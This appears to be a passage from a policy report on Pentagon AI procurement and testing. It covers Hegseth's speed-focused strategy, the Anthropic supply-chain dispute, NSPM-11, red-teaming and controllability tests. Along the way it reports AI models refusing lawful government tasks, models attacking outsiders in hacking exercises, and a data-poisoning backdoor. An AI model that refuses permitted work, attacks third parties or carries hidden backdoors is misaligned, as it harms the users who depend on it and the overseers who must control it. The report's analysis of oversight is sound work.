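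Hegseth did not define alignment or estimate either risk. AI researchers use the word for making a system pursue the goals that people intend, which is close to what the White House later called steerability in NSPM-11. That meaning fits better in a passage about deploying AI. But the memorandum elsewhere uses "aligned" in its everyday sense, as in a policy aligned with the president's plan, so the sentence might instead refer to officials who have not yet agreed with each other. If Hegseth meant the technical sense, he ranked a hidden safety property below speed and gave rivalry as the reason.

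### What the memorandum measures

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects". One, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help run battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Many of his orders set deadlines.

| What Hegseth ordered | Time limit |
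|---|---|
| Show progress on each project to senior officials | Every month |
| Have the intended users demonstrate each project | 6 months |
| Name at least three more projects per service or command | 30 days |
| Put the latest commercial models into use | 30 days after public release |
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 90 days |
| Add "any lawful use" terms to AI contracts | 180 days |

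The Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates the Pentagon's AI work, also had to measure how quickly the projects deployed AI and make those figures a focus of its monthly reports. It ranks a longer list of other AI projects "by speed and impact". It also measures how much people use each system and how much it helps their missions, and future funding will depend mainly on these results.

Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, objected that this rewards rapid adoption instead of reliability or performance. That slightly overstates the problem. A system that kept failing would do little for soldiers' missions, and they would probably stop using it, so usage and mission impact are reasonable measures of visible reliability. But the unclassified text sets no measure for robustness, controllability or resistance to misuse, although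 the classified annex may. By the multitask argument, programmes are likely to neglect these properties.

Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters three days later, he said barriers in areas including test and evaluation were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

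His wording probably means that he saw the testing rules themselves as an obstacle, because in the memorandum he grouped testing with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". It could also mean that he wanted to remove obstacles to testing, such as a shortage of test ranges. In the later counter-drone memoranda, he treated approvals as an obstacle too.

### Updating models within 30 days

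The 30-day rule leaves little time for testing, but thorough testing is still possible. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 long tasks. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. If each run lasts 30 hours, 125 copies running at once would finish in 30 days. It is harder to decide which unusual situations to test and to work out why a model behaved as it did. That work takes experts, and running more copies doesn't speed it up.

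Rapid updates can also remove hidden faults. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, attempts to attack outsiders almost disappeared in the Claude models after Mythos 5 but became more common over three successive OpenAI models. A buyer who replaced each model within 30 days would have removed a serious fault by updating Claude and acquired one by updating OpenAI's models, and ordinary performance scores would not have shown the difference.

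### The cuts at the test office

Seven months before the AI strategy, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had judged the Predator drone unsuitable in 2001. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress created the test office because the military services were not testing weapons adequately and lawmakers were not getting the information they needed.

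The office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians and 12 military, a defence official told DefenseScoop. Hegseth's order of 28 May 2025 cut this to 46, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. The number of military staff rose to 15, so all the staff cuts were to civilian positions. He also ended the office's contractor support, which removed another 100 to 200 people. In total, the office stood to lose roughly 150 to 250 people.

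Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. Even with 250 fewer people, that is $1.2 million per person, so the estimate must either include much more than salaries or be too high. He also gave speed as a reason, citing an internal review that had found redundant functions affecting the department's ability to field the best systems quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office*, 2025).

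The office mainly oversees tests, and the services run most of them. If the review was right about redundancy, the remaining staff could still do the essential work. Hegseth also let the director ask for more money after a 60-day adjustment period. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* objected that a smaller office can oversee less. In October 2025, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross told Hegseth they had seen no evidence that the department had assessed the effects of the cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

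The order's main stated purpose was to save money, and it was not specifically about AI. But the remaining staff must also evaluate any AI that programmes build into major weapons, and the office's reports are one of the few ways outsiders learn about hidden faults.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" had already led to a conflict with Anthropic. US intelligence and defence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

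In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given the grave consequences of a mistake, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The warfare argument is about a hidden safety property, since it concerns how a model behaves in rare and dangerous conditions, while the surveillance argument is about law and values.

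On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and it refused on 26 February. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March under two laws. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

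Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, 2026) and made a final ruling in August. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court said a suspension would have forced the military to keep an unwanted AI supplier "in the middle of a significant ongoing military conflict" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). It upheld the designation in September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

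| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic | To punish its public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The appeals judges did not dispute the Californian court's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

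### The supplier as a hidden risk

The government argued that a supplier's control over its model is itself a hidden danger. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. The experiment in which 250 planted documents created a backdoor in a language model suggests that a hidden backdoor is technically possible.

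The government also pointed to Anthropic's past behaviour. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these refusals had stopped government users more than once. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Michael said raised doubts about whether the software would keep working. Michael also said the company had suggested that the Pentagon call Anthropic in real time to request exceptions to its two limits on Claude's use.

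The Californian court found little support for the fear of sabotage. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users ask it. The installed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. Claude's refusals of tasks at a public health agency involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation abroad. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed him that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

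The appeals court considered future versions of Claude as well as the installed one. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new model, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", the majority wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas had said at the hearing that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that the law does not require bad intent.

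The Pentagon's underlying worry is reasonable. A trial can easily miss a refusal trained into a model. If a model refuses one lawful request in 1,000, it has a 74% chance of refusing none of 300 test requests. If a crew then discovers the refusal in combat, it has lost control of its equipment at the worst time.

But this worry applies to every supplier of large language models. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and signing an "any lawful use" clause does not change what a developer has trained its model to do. Excluding one company therefore leaves most of the technical risk in place. The Pentagon also did not explain in its records why testing each model before use would be insufficient. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's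 lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply stop buying a model that did not suit it.

The government's stronger argument is that the military, rather than its supplier, should decide how to use AI within the law. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. An army would find it equally intolerable for its rifle maker to choose its targets. That is a good reason to insist on the clause or buy from someone else, even if the supplier has no secret access.

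The dispute could also affect what other suppliers tell the Pentagon. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that knows its model is unreliable in some rare situation might then prefer to leave that limit out of a contract. The majority's reasoning leaves room for a supplier to state its doubts openly and still sign. It is too early to know which will happen.

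The case also shows that competition between suppliers does not always make a company give way. Hegseth used the availability of rivals to pressure Anthropic, which gave up most of its restrictions but accepted exclusion to keep the last two. Those two were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems, so the dispute was not about removing a safety feature from a model.

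### The case for speed

The strongest reason to hurry is that rivals are also improving. Chinese companies released five major models in about a month early in 2026, offering many of the capabilities of leading American models at a fraction of the price, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. If a military takes two years to approve each model, its staff could be using older technology than an enemy can buy. Michael argued that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

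Withholding a useful tool also does harm, even in peacetime. If a tenth of the three million people with access to GenAI.mil each saved an hour a week by using it, every month of delay would waste about 1.3 million hours of work. Releasing tools early also exposes visible faults sooner, because users complain about them.

Mike Brown, a former director of the Pentagon unit that buys commercial technology, said he was "very enthused" about the strategy together with the department's other reforms, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute liked the idea of treating AI like electricity, as something many systems need, instead of as a separate programme. But he said the foundational issue was how the military would know whether an AI system's results were accurate enough to use.

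The case for speed is much stronger for some projects than for others. An office assistant's mistakes usually waste a few minutes of somebody's time, so it makes sense to field it quickly and fix it later. But if software that helps choose targets makes a mistake, people may die, and the fault may not appear until a real battle. Hegseth applied the same measures of deployment speed to both kinds of project. His sentence about imperfect alignment would be easy to defend if it covered only projects like the office assistant.

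The Pentagon wanted full control over lawful uses as well as speed. To keep that control, it removed Claude, even though the tool was running on its classified systems during the war with Iran.

### Orders on paper and evidence of harm

Hegseth ordered the test office to shrink by half, gave a board the power to waive testing rules, and told officials to judge AI projects largely by speed, use and impact. Officials kept up the pressure in a memorandum of 30 November 2026, which set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

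Evidence that these changes have made any weapon less safe is much harder to find. The board can waive tests, but the Pentagon has not published a list of the waivers the board has granted. The closest measurements are GAO's 2026 figures on late security assessments. These figures don't count faults, and a late assessment may still find the same flaws.

There is also no good evidence that visible reliability held up while hidden safety declined, as the claim predicts, because the Pentagon has not published comparable results for either. The memorandum is better evidence about motive, because the official in charge named a race as his reason for accepting the risk. The role of rivalry was uncertain in the cases of the Patriot and of weapons with poor cybersecurity.

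The test office cuts also make the evidence harder to interpret. If half the staff finds half as many faults, the office's reports will look the same as if weapons had become twice as safe.

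## Requirements meant to make hidden safety visible

After the cuts to its test office, the Pentagon relies more on the requirements suppliers must meet before it pays them. A requirement protects a hidden property only if someone can check that property and a supplier that fails the check risks losing the sale. Buyers have four main tools: attacks by an independent team, tests outside the intended conditions, a written argument called an assurance case, and monitoring after the system enters service.

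### Attack teams and DARPA's SABER programme

An independent attack team, or red team, tries to break a system the way an enemy would. The Pentagon testers who took over a weapon's computers within a day worked this way and found weaknesses that decades of peacetime service might not have shown.

DARPA started SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 to do the same for military AI. Researchers had mostly attacked AI models in laboratories, and nobody had a settled way to judge how those attacks would work against a vehicle in the field. SABER is meant to build and equip a red team that can serve as a model, then have it attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. The team can combine methods, such as jamming a sensor while a deceptive pattern confuses the camera. RAND found many such attacks impractical, so the exercises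 should help show which are worth defending against.

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but an unsuccessful one proves much less because the result depends on the team's skill and time. A buyer can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the flaws on the first team's list, so it may have found a quarter of all the flaws, which would make 60 in total. Together the teams found 30, so about 30 would remain.

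Biologists use this method to count fish. It usually underestimates the number of software flaws, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. But a buyer who had hired only the first team would have seen 20 flaws found and fixed, and might have thought the work was done.

### Tests outside the intended conditions

A supplier tends to test a system in the conditions that the contract describes. The buyer can require tests in other conditions, such as fog, a dirty lens, a failed sensor or an enemy who crawls under a cardboard box. Such tests are the most direct check on robustness, and they would have exposed the game agent that ran past the coin.

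Ten conditions with three settings each make 59,049 combinations (3^10), too many to test them all. But a well-chosen set of fewer than 20 runs can include every pair of settings at least once, so a fault that requires only two unusual conditions together has a chance to appear. These runs may still miss a fault that requires three, and they will miss any fault that depends on a condition nobody listed.

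The buyer also has to keep some test conditions secret. If a supplier knows that the test includes fog, it can train the system on fog and not on smoke, and the result will not show how the system handles conditions it was not trained for.

### Assurance cases and the Nimrod

An assurance case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It might start with the claim that a drone will not attack outside its assigned area. The writers break this into smaller claims about navigation, software and loss of radio contact, then attach evidence to each, such as test results or calculations. The method can cover events that nobody can stage, like the loading accident that worried the physicists who reviewed the Trident missile. Readers can also see which claims lack evidence. But a case covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and people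 who have already decided a system is safe can write a persuasive case for it.

In 2005, Britain completed a safety case, an assurance case about safety, for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe in a compartment with no fire detector or extinguisher. The danger had built up over 20 years. The pipe dated from about 1969, and engineers extended the hot-air system in 1979. They first fitted air-to-air refuelling equipment in 1982, when Britain urgently needed longer patrols during the Falklands War, and made it permanent in 1989.

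The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and the defence research company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, without making this clear to the ministry. The ministry accepted the work, and QinetiQ supported it without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Everyone involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

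Officials could check that the safety case existed much more easily than they could check its reasoning, so a requirement meant to expose a hidden hazard gave the ministry another visible task to complete. Haddon-Cave blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had taught officials to worry more about budgets than airworthiness. No rival was rushing the safety case, so the wartime refuelling equipment is a better example of competitive pressure, although the seven years between the war and the permanent version left time to re-examine it.

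Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who know the aircraft write most of each one. He also recommended an independent regulator for military flying, which Britain set up in 2010. A buyer could further require the first page of a safety case to list every open hazard and name the official who accepts each one.

### Monitoring and incident reports after fielding

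Monitoring can find faults that tests missed, because real use creates conditions the tests did not include. It works best when users pool their reports. Suppose a jammer has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses. A base that uses the jammer 500 times a year would see the fault once in 20 years, on average, and would probably treat it as a fluke. If forty such bases sent their reports to one office, the office would see about two cases a year.

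Incident reporting can help only after somebody has suffered the first incident. Some faults also leave no incident to report, as when militants watched the Predator's video. And reports don't help if nobody acts on them, as happened with the false missile tracks reported before the Patriot shootdowns.

The Pentagon encourages continuous monitoring of its AI, but its staff don't always know whether it will happen. GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for recognising targets, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project after deployment. Four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. The sample was small, and some projects were at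 an early stage.

The office that should help them is also very small. The Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counted 378 uses of AI across the department, or 126 for each filled post.

### What NSPM-11 requires

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 puts assurance among its four main policies, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Under this wording, a supplier can design a system to be controllable without anybody showing that it is. The White House defined the four properties but set no minimum level for any of them.

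The next requirement is for rigorous measures, including test and evaluation, to assure "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability". Of the four properties, that list includes only reliability, which ordinary trials already measure best. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on all four, and the standard test methods it orders may cover the other three. But an official in a hurry could reasonably read the text as requiring tests of reliability and security, and assume steerability without testing it.

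The most specific requirement is that agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This addresses the worry behind the Anthropic dispute. The rule on changes could also protect hidden safety, because American regulators lacked something close to it when Boeing made MCAS more powerful. However, a contractual clause binds only the company that signs it, so it does nothing about a backdoor that a third party planted in the training data, which the company may not know about either.

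As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the four policies will become contract requirements. That would give suppliers a financial reason to care about hidden properties, but only if the contracts include ways to check them.

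Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, reached different verdicts on the memorandum in separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements instead of a trade-off. The government depends on models it did not build and cannot replicate, so it needs its own way to trust them. He calls the standard precise but adds that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it", and he wants Congress to put the main elements into law and fund independent evaluation.

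Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that handles requests to approve autonomous weapons, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits. He likes the emphasis on holding commanders responsible. But he questions whether anyone will believe this administration will carry out the policy, since it has shown little respect for limits on its power. He also asked how the United States gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company.

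Nguyen's confidence depends on tests that did not yet exist when he wrote, and Horowitz has doubts about the people who would have to apply them. The memorandum's deadlines provide an early way to check both views.

### The deadlines of September and October 2026

The White House gave agencies until 3 September (90 days) for some tasks and until 3 October (120 days) for others. The table lists the tasks that matter most for assurance.

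| What NSPM-11 ordered | Due | Would outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Probably, since the Pentagon published the 2023 version |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Not necessarily |
| Classified annex | 3 September | No |
| Plan for computing power, including an AI test range | 3 September | Not necessarily |
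| Strategy for AI risk, with baseline security practices | 3 October | Only after White House review |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | Only where appropriate, after White House review |

None of these documents appears to have become public by early December 2026. Agencies may still have met some deadlines, since a team could have sent the test methods to the White House on time without announcing it. The evidence of a missed deadline is strongest for the directive, because GAO, writing six weeks after it was due, still described Hegseth's January strategy as the most recent step in the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI.

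The Pentagon did finish other rules that summer. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported that its new procedures for AI-assisted programming, titled "Accelerated Mission Software", took effect on 8 September. The Pentagon is also going ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command. Its leaders plan to send guidance to the forces by 4 December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, according to Vincent. The command could have a commander before the public has seen the new rules for the weapons it is supposed to promote.

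A late directive may still be better than a rushed one. In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the update would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an incident, hoping that an ally would then close its bases to US forces.

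### Testing and senior review under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is the public rule until an update appears. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected.

The testing rules apply to both kinds, however the Pentagon buys them. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", and must analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator. After the main operational test, the military must test further changes to check they haven't weakened critical safety features.

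Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Trials have demonstrated it, including crew training |
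| Failures, tampering and hacking | The design addresses them | Protections are in place, and somebody monitors for changes |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have covered possible enemy action, and engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
| Law | Preliminary review | Complete review |

The requirements closely match the hidden properties that earlier programmes neglected. They apply before development, when fixing a design is cheap, and again before use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings restarts the process.

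The exemptions are large, though. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review if an operator can intervene and they select only equipment as targets. A Patriot battery protecting a base would probably qualify, since its crew can abort a missile. But Patriot's computer also classified its targets as equipment in 2003, wrongly. The testing rules would still apply to such a battery, but testing had already revealed Patriot's problem, and no senior official had a duty to respond.

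The directive does not cover autonomous cyber weapons. That exclusion looks worse since the summer of 2026, when models in hacking exercises broke into the computers of real organisations. The directive also leaves out software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating the existing definitions instead.

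The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's waiver does not cover the testing rules. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, according to the entry for *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

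Nobody outside the department can judge how well the reviews work. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss which weapons had gone through them (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)), and it had said little more by June 2026 (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026)). The directive also gives the independent test office several jobs, including setting standards for realistic tests. In February 2026 that office had only 15 of roughly 110 rapid-route programmes on its oversight list (Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)). With few staff, it may only be able to check that a weapon's paperwork is complete, which is how the Nimrod's safety case passed.

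### Britain's JSP 936

The British rules are broader and less specific about weapons. The Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers all the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, and deals with quality, safety and security from planning through to use. Teams assess each project's ethical risks, and riskier projects need more senior approval, up to ministers in the most serious cases. A targeting assistant could avoid the two American reviews because it is not legally a weapon, but in Britain it would still need a risk assessment.

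Each major defence organisation in Britain also has to name a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officers' joint report, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), describes work on governance, risk management, training and accountability, most of it preparatory. A named officer makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk, which was hard after the Nimrod fire. But a broad rule relies on thousands of people to judge risk themselves, and a team that doesn't suspect a hidden fault will give its project a low rating.

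Directive 3000.09 suits fully autonomous weapons better because it lists what officials must verify, while JSP 936 is better suited to the AI models now spreading through planning and intelligence work. Neither sets a maximum failure rate.

### Should AI meet the thresholds set for older weapons?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that such numbers should come from outside the AI industry. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of risk. Starr held that experts should estimate a technology's risks and that society should decide, through its democratic institutions, how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people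 exposed.

They argue that a race with China is no reason to abandon such limits, because the United States settled them during a nuclear arms race. They accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without keeping their engineering meaning. For example, a weapons tester would not call it red-teaming to spend a week typing difficult questions into a chatbot. They conclude that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, must meet the same established defence thresholds as everything else. They also warn that lower standards could weaken the United States, because adversaries would exploit the flaws.

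Competitive pressure can also lead the buyer to lower the standard openly. But a threshold only helps if someone can tell whether a system meets it, and Butler and Finelli showed that confirming very low failure rates by testing can take too long to be practical. Because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate, MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's long-standing system safety standard, sets the required amount of safety work according to how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. Software that could kill people with nobody able to intervene requires the most work, including analysis of its design and code and intensive safety testing.

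A large language model can't fully satisfy that requirement, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that engineers can't read the way they read code. If applied honestly, the old standard would probably keep such models out of roles where they alone decide to fire, but allow them where an independent person or device can stop them. That would be sensible and less drastic than a ban.

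Khlaaf and Myers West make a weaker argument when they reject comparisons with human performance. As they point out, AI fails in different ways from people, so an average can mislead. But soldiers who don't get the new system will use something else, which can be very dangerous, as the Humvee was. A fixed threshold that ignores the alternative could keep a safer weapon out of service.

### Turning "controllable" into a number

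No supplier could fail NSPM-11's definition of controllability, the ability to monitor and correct a system, because it doesn't state how fast, how often or in what conditions. Suppose the Army is buying 10,000 attack drones that find their own targets. It could write:

- If the operator sends a stop command at least five seconds before impact, the drone breaks off its attack within two seconds.
- If the drone loses contact, it attacks only inside the area and time window set before launch, and breaks off when either limit is reached.
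- The drone does this at least 99% of the time, shown with 95% confidence, in each of four conditions: a clear radio link, a jammed link, several hours into a flight, and when one operator supervises ten drones.

The second line follows Directive 3000.09. A stricter rule requiring the drone to abort whenever it loses contact would let the enemy stop every attack with a jammer. The third line includes a test several hours into a flight because Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder from a few turns earlier.

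By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, the Army needs 299 trials without a failure in each condition, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. That makes 1,196 trials for the four conditions. It is important to test the conditions separately. If the Army ran 299 trials in total and only ten involved jamming, a drone that broke the rules in one out of ten jammed flights would have a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing all ten.

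A test that allows no failures can reject a good supplier's drone. A drone that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a tenth of the failure rate the Army allows, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. The Army can reduce the chance of rejecting such a drone, while keeping the same 95% confidence, by paying for more trials and allowing a few failures.

| Failures allowed | Trials per condition | Chance that a drone failing once in 1,000 passes |
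|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

Even if all 1,196 trials destroyed a $35,000 drone like the LUCAS, they would cost about $42 million, or 12% of the price of 10,000 drones. The real cost should be far lower because the trials can use unarmed drones, many of which would survive. The Army could also run most trials in a simulator and check its results with live flights. Fifty-nine live flights without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the drone obeys at least 95% of the time.

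Requiring 99.9% instead would take 2,995 trials per condition, which is practical only in a simulator. Whether 99% is enough depends on how often operators need the stop command. If they use it in 2% of flights, they would send 200 stop commands in 10,000 flights, and at 99% reliability the drones could fail to obey about two of them.

These tests measure only half of the definition. An operator must also notice that something is wrong, and the Patriot crews show how hard that is. The Army could secretly plant a wrong target in some simulated missions and require crews to catch at least 90% of these targets in time. To demonstrate that rate, crews would have to catch 29 planted targets without a miss. But crews who expect one in every mission will watch far more closely than they would in a war. With one in every 20 missions, the test needs 580 missions, so it would take much longer than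 testing the stop command.

Improving how often crews notice a wrong attack is also more valuable than improving how often the drone obeys an order to stop. If crews notice 90% of wrong attacks and the drone obeys 99% of the time, the Army stops about 89% of them. Raising the drone's obedience to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, whereas raising the share that crews notice to 95% brings the total to about 94%. The supplier can promise an obedient drone and a clear screen, but the Army has to train the crews, and after 2003 it was slow to train them for Patriot.

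The numbers hold only for the software the Army tested. Whenever the Army installs a new model, it must repeat the trials or rely on results for a model it no longer uses. Hegseth's strategy calls for the latest commercial models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to fund new trials. The contract should therefore set a price for repeating them, because a programme office that has to find the money after each update will be tempted to skip them.
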